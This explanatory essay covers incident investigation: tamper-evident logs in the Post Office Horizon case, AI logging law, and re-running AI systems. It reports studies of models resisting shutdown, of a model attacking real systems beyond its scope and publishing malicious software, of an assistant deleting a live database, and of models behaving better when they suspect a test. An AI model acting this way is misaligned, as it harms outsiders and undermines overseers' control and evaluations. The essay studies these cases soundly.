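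A group of subpostmasters led by Alan Bates sued the Post Office. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the judge, Fraser (2019), answered fifteen questions, agreed by both sides, about the Horizon system. He found that Fujitsu's staff could remotely insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. One of Fujitsu's witnesses confirmed that an inserted transaction would look as though the subpostmaster had made it.

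The experts for both sides agreed that anyone with an access role called APPSUP could do more or less whatever they wanted. For many years, everyone in Fujitsu's specialist support team had this role, although internal documents recorded that they were not supposed to. Staff used it 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or nearly once every working day.

Nobody can say what they did on most of those occasions. Fujitsu kept no logs of its privileged users before 2009, and from then until July 2015 the logs recorded only when someone logged on and off. Separate records covered some of the changes, but staff wrote a fair number of those records afterwards. In many cases the person who requested a change was also the person who was supposed to monitor it. In 2011, the accounting firm Ernst & Young had warned about weak controls.

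This does not mean that Fujitsu's staff caused most of the shortfalls. Horizon had many bugs, and Fujitsu's witnesses said that staff used the powerful role for support work. Fraser found that remote changes had affected the reliability of branch accounts in some instances, but the experts could not say with confidence how often staff had used their powers. Log-on and log-off times could not distinguish an honest repair from a careless one or a deliberate fraud.

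### How the court established the facts

The Post Office had publicly denied that anyone could edit the transactions a branch had recorded. Fraser concluded that Fujitsu had tried to keep its ability to do so from the court until shortly before the trial, and might not have fully disclosed it even to the Post Office.

The Post Office at least had a chance to find out when it hired an investigation firm, Second Sight, in 2012. One of its directors, Ian Henderson, testified that Fujitsu's lead engineer, Gareth Jenkins, told him in September 2012 that staff "occasionally used" remote access. To check whether subpostmasters had known about it, Henderson asked for all the 2008 emails of seven Fujitsu employees. He received only some of them, and they were inconclusive. The Post Office ended the firm's appointment in 2015, before he could finish.

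The breakthrough came from Richard Roll, who had worked in the support team from 2001 to 2004. He testified that staff could change a branch's data without the subpostmaster noticing, and that if they could not explain a discrepancy, "it was assumed that the postmaster was to blame". The Post Office's lawyers portrayed him as a junior employee with a hazy memory. The judge believed him because he readily admitted what he could not remember and Fujitsu's internal documents supported him. Fujitsu's own witnesses had accepted by the time they gave evidence that he was right about inserted transactions.

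The most useful documents were the incident records that support staff wrote while trying to fix problems. In February 2006 one specialist noted that a problem had been around for years and affected a number of branches most weeks. In other cases, a visiting engineer or one of the Post Office's own auditors had ruled out a mistake by the subpostmaster, but Fujitsu still closed the case as user error. A Fujitsu manager, Stephen Parker, presented statistics based on these closing labels. Fraser rejected the statistics as unreliable because the labels often contradicted the notes above them.

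Horizon also had a much better record than the one the Post Office normally used. Its audit store held every keystroke from the branches, and the software could write each item only once. But the Post Office had to request this data from Fujitsu, which charged hundreds of pounds for each request above a certain number a year. It relied instead on management data from a system called Credence. Ernst & Young had found that several users could alter Credence's reports without a documented request or approval.

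The two records differed on a £76.09 phone bill that a customer paid at the Lepton branch in October 2012. Credence recorded that the subpostmaster had cancelled the payment, so the Post Office charged the branch for it. He paid, but denied cancelling anything and hired a forensic accountant. Jenkins then checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster had not cancelled the payment. Most people would not hire an accountant over £76.09, and nobody would have found the error if he had let the matter drop.

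### What the legal presumption did to defendants

The Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters itself, and a change in the law made its computer evidence hard to challenge. An Act of 1984 had required anyone who relied on a computer's output in court in England and Wales to show that the computer had been working properly. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office wanted this rule repealed. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and it took effect in 2000.

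Since then, courts had presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) paraphrases this presumption as "the computer is always right". In theory, a defendant only had to show that the software might have been faulty, and the prosecution then had to prove that it was not.

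Subpostmasters had little chance of doing even this. They could see their branch's transactions for only 42 days, or 60 in later years. They could not see Fujitsu's incident records, and they depended on their prosecutor to request the audit data. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010. The Post Office refused to provide some of the Horizon records her lawyers asked for. The jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant.

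The presumption in effect gave Horizon's figures a high likelihood ratio without anyone asking how often the system produced a false shortfall. Fujitsu did not keep full records of false shortfalls, and both Fujitsu and the Post Office had an interest in making the rate look low.

In *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (Holroyde, 2021), the Court of Appeal considered the convictions of 42 people whom the Post Office or its predecessors had prosecuted, and quashed those of 39, including Misra. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

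The Ministry of Justice began reconsidering the presumption in January 2025. It proposed that any reform cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records, such as emails and text messages. An AI agent's log would be hard to classify, because it contains both the user's messages, recorded word for word, and text and commands that the model generated. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a member of the House of Lords later proposed an amendment and a minister promised to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

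Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* cites revelations that the court service in England and Wales covered up a software bug that caused evidence to disappear or be overwritten.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

Software can make later changes to a log detectable by linking the entries with hashes, the short codes that also help to identify a model's weights. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the new message and the previous hash:

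hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, mₙ)

Here mₙ is the nth message, hₙ is its hash, and H is the hash function. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit code, but a toy version is easier to follow. Suppose the software turns each message into a three-digit number. The toy function multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the new message's number, and keeps the last three digits. For the first message, the previous hash is 0.

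In the wholesaler's log, someone at the seller later changes "live" to "test" in the second entry, which changes that message's number from 268 to 512:

| Entry | Original number | Original hash | Number after the edit | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:41: the manager asks the assistant to clear out the old test customers | 417 | 417 | 417 | 417 |
| 18:42: the list of databases labels the real one "live" | 268 | 195 | 512 | 439 |
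| 18:43: the assistant deletes the real database | 935 | 980 | 935 | 544 |

If the editor changes only the message, anyone who recalculates the second hash will get 439 and see that the log still has 195. If the editor also replaces 195 with 439, the mismatch moves to the third entry. That entry's message is unchanged, but its hash depends on the second hash, so it should now be 544 instead of 980.

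The editor can avoid this by replacing the third hash too. The chain then runs 417, 439, 544, and every link is correct. An ordinary computer can rebuild a chain of a million entries in seconds. A hash chain therefore offers no protection against an owner who can rewrite the whole log, unless someone else holds one of the later hashes. If the wholesaler had received 980 on Friday night, a chain that ended in 544 would show that the seller had changed the log.

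A lodged hash also exposes a log that someone has cut short. If someone deletes the third entry, the remaining chain (417, 195) is still valid, and only a person who knows the third hash, 980, can tell that the end is missing.

In the toy version, the editor could easily find another wording that gives the same hash, but no practical way to do this with SHA-256 is known. The editor could still rewrite recent entries before anyone outside receives a hash. If the seller lodged a hash every midnight, the seller would have more than five hours to rewrite the record of the deletion. A digital signature doesn't prevent this, because an owner that holds the signing key can also sign the rewritten version.

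It matters who receives the hash. From 1995, a timestamping company called Surety printed one every week in the *New York Times*. To change the record, Surety would have had to replace the copies in libraries worldwide.

### Proving one entry among a million

To confirm an old entry in a hash chain, the wholesaler would have to recalculate every hash from that entry to the lodged one. This can be slow, as it might involve processing a million messages, including other customers' private data.

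A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The software hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash, the root, remains. The owner gives the root to an outsider for safekeeping.

Suppose a log has four entries, A, B, C and D. The owner can prove that C is in the log without showing the checker the other three entries. The owner supplies C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The checker hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D, then combines that with the hash for A and B. If the final result matches the lodged root, C was in the log when the owner lodged the root.

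Each round of pairing halves the number of hashes, so a tree for a million entries has about 20 levels (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). To prove that an entry is in the tree, the owner needs to supply only about 20 hashes, which take up about 640 bytes with SHA-256.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, works this way. A log's owner can also prove that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. But a dishonest owner could still show one tree to a customer and a different one to a regulator, so the people who receive the roots need to compare them.

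### What an intact log can still hide

Hashes protect an entry only after the software has recorded it. If a Fujitsu employee had inserted a transaction that looked like the subpostmaster's, a hash chain would have protected it just as well as the real ones. A write-once store has the same limitation.

Hashes do not reveal omissions either. A Merkle tree can prove that an entry is in the log, but not that the log includes everything that happened. Fujitsu had no privileged-user logs from before 2009, so a hash chain would have had nothing to protect. A chain for the following six years would have proved that the log-on times were unaltered, but not shown what anyone did after logging on. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that people may deliberately set up logging to suppress useful traces of an AI incident.

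Switched-off logging is a little easier to expose. If the software writes a numbered entry every minute, even when nothing is happening, a pause leaves a gap. But an owner who controls the software could keep these routine entries going while leaving out the tool calls. Having someone else record the same events is safer. If the wholesaler runs its own database server and logs every command that arrives, the seller cannot hide a deletion just by leaving it out of the assistant's log.

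### Signs of editing in an unprotected log

Most investigators will have to work with logs without such protection. Their best hope is often a copy that the editor forgot or could not reach. Tesla's deletion of crash data was discovered because the car had kept its own copy and a record of the upload.

Someone who saw the original records can sometimes detect changes without a copy to compare. Henderson's firm had returned about 16,500 emails and 18,500 other documents to the Post Office, sorted into 1,700 folders. The Post Office later gave the subpostmasters' lawyers documents from this collection for the trial. Henderson noticed that the folders and the original date and time stamps were gone, and he did not think the set was complete. Fraser accepted his evidence but did not know why the two sets differed.

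Another warning sign is a gap, such as missing entry numbers or an hour with no entries from software that normally writes one every minute. Gaps can also have innocent causes. Even Horizon's audit store sometimes had gaps and duplicate entries, which the judge listed among the system's failures. A gap is more suspicious if it covers the moment of the incident and the rest of the log has no others.

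Investigators can also compare the log with other parties' records. The Post Office regularly did this with data from banks, utility companies and the National Lottery, and it has sent branches more than 100,000 corrections a year since 2006. A mismatch shows that at least one record is wrong, but not which one. Fraser calculated that 23% of the disputed corrections involving the bank Santander should not have been issued.

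A mismatch between records doesn't show that anyone edited them, either. Fujitsu's timestamps and Credence's differed by an hour, which could make two unedited records of the same sale look inconsistent. One would expect that difference if only one system adjusted for summer time.

The wholesaler may be luckier, because agents often send copies of their evidence elsewhere. The assistant's software received the list of databases at 18:42 and passed it to the model. If the model ran on another company's servers, that company may still have the text, including the label "live". The seller could edit its own log but not that copy. The wholesaler would have to ask for the copy before it expired, perhaps within 30 days. If one company had supplied both the assistant and the model, there might be no outside copy.

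### What the law requires developers to keep

The EU's AI Act includes duties to keep logs and to avoid disturbing a system after an incident. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require developers of the most powerful models to report incidents.

| Rule | Main duty | Applies from | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically | 2 December 2027 | Much of the choice of what to record |
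| AI Act, Article 19 | Developers must keep the logs they control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 | Possession of what may be the only copy |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Organisations that use the systems must do the same | 2 December 2027 | Possession of their own logs, and deletion after the minimum period |
| AI Act, Article 73(6) | Developers must inform the authorities before an investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes | 2 August 2026 | The decision to alter it, once they have given notice |
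| SB 53 | Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it | 1 January 2026 | The judgment that an event qualifies, and the description of it |
| RAISE Act | Developers must report such an incident within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Largely the same |

For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, the first three duties start in August 2028 instead. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the delay comes from an amending regulation the EU published on 24 July 2026.

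Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering the first three sections of Chapter III, which include the other three articles but not Article 73. The incident rule in Article 73 therefore seems to have kept its original date. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponement includes the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. The incident rule probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

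Even then, Article 73(6) will require the developer to notify the authorities, but not to get their permission. The rule refers to changes that a developer makes while investigating, so it would probably not cover a routine repair made before anyone suspected an incident, like the one that erased the agents' messages at OpenAI. None of the four articles would help the furniture wholesaler, because tidying up customer records is not a high-risk use.

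The American laws apply to even fewer incidents. SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its categories of critical incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only outside tests designed to provoke this, and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours.

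A report under SB 53 must give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the company was using the model internally. It does not have to include any logs, and California's public-records law does not require the state to release it. Members of the public can report incidents to the same state office, but they will rarely have the records to show that an event meets the definition.

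Other laws limit what a developer can destroy. For example, American companies generally have to preserve relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit. But as Tesla's case showed, the harshest penalties depend on proof of intent, which is difficult to establish once the evidence is gone.

None of the rules in the table requires a developer to file a hash of its logs with a regulator. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long and would not reveal any user's messages. If a developer filed one every day, it could still leave things out of its logs, but the regulator could tell if it later rewrote the previous day's entries.

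## What does running the system again add, and what can it not settle?

Even an unaltered log can't show whether the wholesaler's customer database would have survived if the manager had listed the test customers by name. To find out, someone has to run the assistant again with that change.

Archaeologists do something similar on a smaller scale. They can't refight a battle, but they can fire muskets of the period, or good copies, to learn how far the balls carry and how they deform on impact. Calculation alone gives only a rough idea of the range. Without air, a ball fired level from shoulder height at 450 metres a second would travel about 240 metres in the roughly half a second before it hit the ground. But air slows the ball sharply, and it bounces and rolls after landing. These effects are easier to measure than to calculate.

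Test shots reproduce only how a weapon fires, so they can help an archaeologist estimate where a line of men stood, but not whether an officer ordered them to fire. Re-running an AI system can reproduce much more of the original event, including the wording of the instructions the system received, if somebody saved what the re-run needs.

### What has to be the same

An investigator first needs the same weights to repeat Friday's job faithfully. A customer who uses the model over the internet depends on the provider for those weights, and providers update and retire models. For example, OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, and outsiders could not test that version afterwards.

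The investigator also needs the full prompt, the same tools with the same permissions, the same settings (including any safety filters), and copies of the databases and any stored notes from before the deletion. The date can matter too, because the manager wanted the job done "before Monday" and the model may treat the request differently if its system prompt gives Wednesday's date.

Tools also make the system harder to rerun. An investigator can play back the database's recorded replies only while the assistant issues the same commands as before. Once it issues a new command, no recorded reply exists, so the investigator needs a working copy of the database or a program that generates plausible replies.

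### Why the same request can produce different answers

Even if the investigator has all of this, the assistant may behave differently when run again. The model only assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software then picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

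In practice, a model given the same prompt at temperature zero often doesn't produce the same output. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

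The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would round 1,000 + 8 to 1,010. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

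The answers varied mainly because the server was also handling other people's requests. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its long sums, so each answer depends slightly on how busy the server is. Many engineers had blamed the chips, which do thousands of calculations at once and may finish them in an unpredictable order. But when the team repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, the results were identical.

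The team rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition stayed the same for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. The fix slowed the system. In a test with a smaller model, a 26-second job took 55 seconds with the first version and 42 with an improved one. Within weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described how the approach had been built into SGLang, a program for running models.

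The investigator may also need the same hardware the system originally ran on. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the chips can significantly change a model's responses. The problem is worst in models that reason at length, because a small rounding difference near the start can lead to a different line of reasoning.

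The fix cannot recover Friday's answer unless the provider was already using it on Friday, because without it the rounding depended on how many other people were using the server at 18:43. If the provider had used it and also saved the random numbers used to choose each token, investigators could replay the run exactly on the same hardware and software. The replay could also expose an edited log. If someone had changed "live" to "test" in the list of databases, the model might respond to the edited list with different words from those in the log.

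Few investigators will be so lucky. Agents also add variation, because, as Gruber and Hilgert note, each step depends jointly on the model, its surroundings and the growing context. The practical alternative is to run the system many times and measure how often a given behavior occurs.

### Changing one condition at a time

Once investigators can measure a rate, they can change one condition and see whether the rate changes, which proved informative in a 2025 dispute. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. Some models interfered even after being told to allow the shutdown.

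One possible explanation was that the models had acquired something like a drive to survive. Another was that they had received conflicting orders, since a model that accepts the shutdown cannot finish the problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested these explanations in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of five conditions:

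| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
| An advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| A clearer instruction that the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The clearer instruction, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

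If Gemini had been protecting itself, the threat of replacement should have made it resist more. The last row also suggests that it wasn't protecting itself, because it accepted a shutdown that no longer interfered with its work. With the clearer instruction, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied in all of about 500 runs each, with or without the threat.

The comparison between the second and third rows is imperfect. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown, so they also told it to keep requesting the next problem. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore be due to clearer instructions on how to comply.

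The rates also depend on what counts as resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any delay, even a quick look at the files, while Palisade counted only successful sabotage. By Palisade's measure, Gemini complied in every run that included an instruction to allow the shutdown.

Palisade had meanwhile tried its own clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Another OpenAI model, codex-mini, still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it even if its task was unfinished. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their environment, it reduced resistance less than their own wording did. Palisade replied that DeepMind's key phrase, which said the shutdown took precedence over all other instructions, had not eliminated resistance in every model Palisade tested.

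The two teams also got different results when they made the consequences for the model more severe. Palisade found that models resisted more after a warning that they would never run again, whereas DeepMind's threat of replacement had no effect. Both results may be right, because DeepMind added its threat to an instruction that already established which order took priority, and the threat may have been unable to change behavior any further. Rerunning a system with one condition changed shows the effect of that change only under the other conditions used in the test.

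Palisade agreed that the models mostly resisted in order to finish their task, and said it had never claimed that they wanted to survive. A commenter on DeepMind's post raised a different objection, that a clear order might override a model's reasoning about the advantages of staying switched on without removing that reasoning. The re-runs can't rule this out, because they measure which instructions change the behaviour and only indirectly test the reasoning behind it.

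### How many runs are enough?

Zero cases in 1,000 runs doesn't mean that a behaviour never happens. If it has probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing it in 1,000 runs is only 9.5%. To raise that chance to 95%, an investigator needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

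or about 30,000 runs.

By the same formula, a behavior that occurs at a rate of 3/n or more has at most about a 5% chance of never appearing in n runs. DeepMind's 1,000 runs without resistance are therefore good evidence that Gemini's rate under those conditions was below about 0.3%. For o3 and o4-mini, with 500 runs each, the limit is about 0.6%. A model that resisted 0.3% of the time would still do so about 3,000 times in a million shutdowns.

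Small experiments are easy to over-interpret. Suppose someone had tried DeepMind's clearer instruction only ten times and seen no resistance. Even if the instruction had no effect and the resistance rate was still 16%, ten compliant runs in a row would happen about 17% of the time (0.84¹⁰). With 1,000 runs, seeing no resistance by chance would be practically impossible.

These calculations assume that each run is an independent test of the conditions that matter. A thousand runs of one prompt limit the rate only for that prompt, and a user may phrase the request in a way nobody tried. Runs from the same point in a transcript can also be so similar that more of them add little. Anthropic had this problem when it compared a model's answers immediately after dangerous actions with its answers after other actions, and noted that more samples from the same actions would barely improve the precision.

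Long tasks are hard to repeat many times. Each run in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Repeating even a ten-hour task 30,000 times would take 300,000 hours of agent work, or about 34 years if the runs were done one after another.

### Starting from the middle of a real incident

Investigators can save time by restarting from a decisive moment in a transcript and running only the next few steps. Anthropic did this with the most serious of its July incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The model had written throughout that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic accepted the model's account and said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise.

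Anthropic later tested the explanation by returning to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and changing the evidence it saw. When the evidence suggested that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in more of the re-runs, up from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time in either case. If a mistaken belief had been driving the behaviour, correcting the belief should have reduced it.

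Anthropic therefore withdrew its explanation and conceded that it had relied too much on what the model said it believed. It now attributes the incident to biased reasoning and recklessness. The original transcript contained signs of both but could not show what the model would have done with better evidence.

Stronger interventions did change the behaviour. After one line stating plainly that the target was a live machine on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own steps followed the reminder. A developer could use this result, for example by repeating important limits during a long task.

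The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran similar experiments on the incident from its own tests. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs of one security challenge, across several models. The original test therefore already consisted of repeated runs. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of 43 runs, or 21% (95% confidence interval roughly 11% to 35%).

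In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the worst of these runs from just before the attack. When a long task fills the context window, the agent's software replaces the earlier steps with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every re-run they observed, even though, when they asked, it usually answered correctly that this would harm someone real.

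The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 re-runs. That is 12%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

Both teams used an AI model to simulate the tools' replies after the restart, so that nobody outside could be harmed. These replies may differ from what the real systems would have returned. A restored transcript also contains the model's earlier misbehaviour, and Anthropic acknowledges that a model may misbehave in a re-run partly because it is continuing what it had started. Such experiments are better for comparing conditions than for estimating how often an incident would arise from scratch.

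Outsiders would find it hard to repeat this work. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, but the model ran without the security filters the company puts on its public models, so someone who tried the same steps on a filtered version would be testing a different system.

### From a tendency to a single event

Another of Anthropic's incidents shows that a single run can misrepresent how a model usually behaves. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts, eventually realised that they were real, and stopped. When Anthropic restored the transcript and ran the model again, the model continued the attack in most of the re-runs. Anthropic concluded that the good outcome may have been luck. An investigator with only the original transcript might have concluded that the model would reliably stop once it realised the accounts were real.

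The model did stop, and the transcript would still be true even if the model carried on in a thousand re-runs. Likewise, an investigator who finds that the wholesaler's assistant nearly always leaves the real database alone in re-runs has not shown that it did so on Friday.

Rates can still help to explain a single event, because they supply the figures that a likelihood ratio needs. Suppose nobody trusts the log, and the question is whether the real database carried the label "test" or "live" on Friday. The investigator runs the job 200 times with each label. These numbers are invented, but say the assistant deletes the database 180 times when the label is "test" and four times when it is "live". The likelihood ratio is

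0.90 / 0.02 = 45

If both labels were equally plausible beforehand, the deletion raises the probability of a "test" label to about 98%.

But if only one real database in a hundred carries the wrong label, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and the probability that this one was mislabeled rises to only 31%. The deletion would more likely be one of the rare failures with a correct label. Investigators can expect to see such failures because they don't choose incidents at random. An assistant with thousands of customers will produce some rare failures, and customers complain about those jobs.

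Re-runs therefore work best alongside traces. If the database server kept its own record of the label, that record would settle the question more directly than re-runs could. Re-runs could then show how much the label mattered.

### When the model suspects a test

Unlike a musket fired by an archaeologist, a model may behave differently when it is run again, because the re-run can contain clues that it is a re-run. In DeepMind's shutdown experiment, Gemini's written reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. This happened in 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance instruction, and in 89% of the much smaller number with one.

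Such suspicions can distort a result in either direction. A model may attack more freely than it would in reality if it thinks its targets are simulated, or behave better than usual if it recognises that its conduct is being tested.

The second possibility complicates the comparison between Mythos 5 and its successors. Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. However, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of its conduct, in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. The researchers could not tell how much of the drop in attempts came from better training and how much from recognising the test.

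OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% its reasoning correctly identified its tool results as fabricated. The researchers left it out of their analysis of the original incident because it detected the simulation too often.

Järviniemi and colleagues sensibly recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 wrote this while it was attacking real people. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model may behave well only when it suspects a test. If so, more runs of the same test will give a more precise estimate of how often it misbehaves under test, but not of how often it misbehaves in real use.

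UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, so the problem may be growing. Investigators can make a re-run more convincing by starting from a genuine transcript, with real files and real delays, but each simulated reply gives the model another chance to detect something wrong.

### Uber's second attempt at Tempe

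A developer that re-runs its own system decides which conditions to change and which results to publish. Its report is therefore another account from a party with a stake in the findings, even if every figure in it is correct.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's data gave the order of events. According to Fortune (2019), the radar first registered Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. It then changed the classification several times and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. The investigators found that the software's design "did not include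 a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

Uber later revised the software and ran the new version on the sensor data from the crash. Global News reports that the company told the NTSB the new software would have detected Herzberg 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before impact, and started braking half a second later. In the actual crash, the software did not identify a collision as imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact.

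The figures are at least consistent with one another. A car that covers 88 metres in 4.5 seconds is travelling at about 44 mph, and four seconds before impact it would have been about 78 metres away. A hard stop from that speed on a dry road takes about 25 metres. If the simulation was right, the car would have stopped well short of her.

The simulation also suggests that in the original crash, the sensors collected enough information and the old software misused it. Both versions of the software worked from the same sensor data, so if the new one could detect Herzberg in time, that data was sufficient. The logged changes of classification suggest the same thing.

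The test is much weaker evidence that the revised car was safe. Uber's engineers already knew about this crash when they changed the software, so passing the test doesn't show how the car would handle situations they hadn't seen. A car that often braked for no reason would also have passed. To judge the new version fairly, the NTSB would have needed results from situations Uber had not prepared for, including many in which the car should have kept going.

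The log is more trustworthy about what went wrong, because the car recorded the classifications before anyone had a crash to explain, and they are embarrassing to Uber. Investigators could also use the classifications to check the simulator. If the old software, running on the same sensor data, changed its classifications in the same way at the same moments, investigators would have good reason to believe what the simulator showed about the new software. If the old software instead recognised Herzberg promptly, the simulator would be leaving out something that mattered on the night of the crash.
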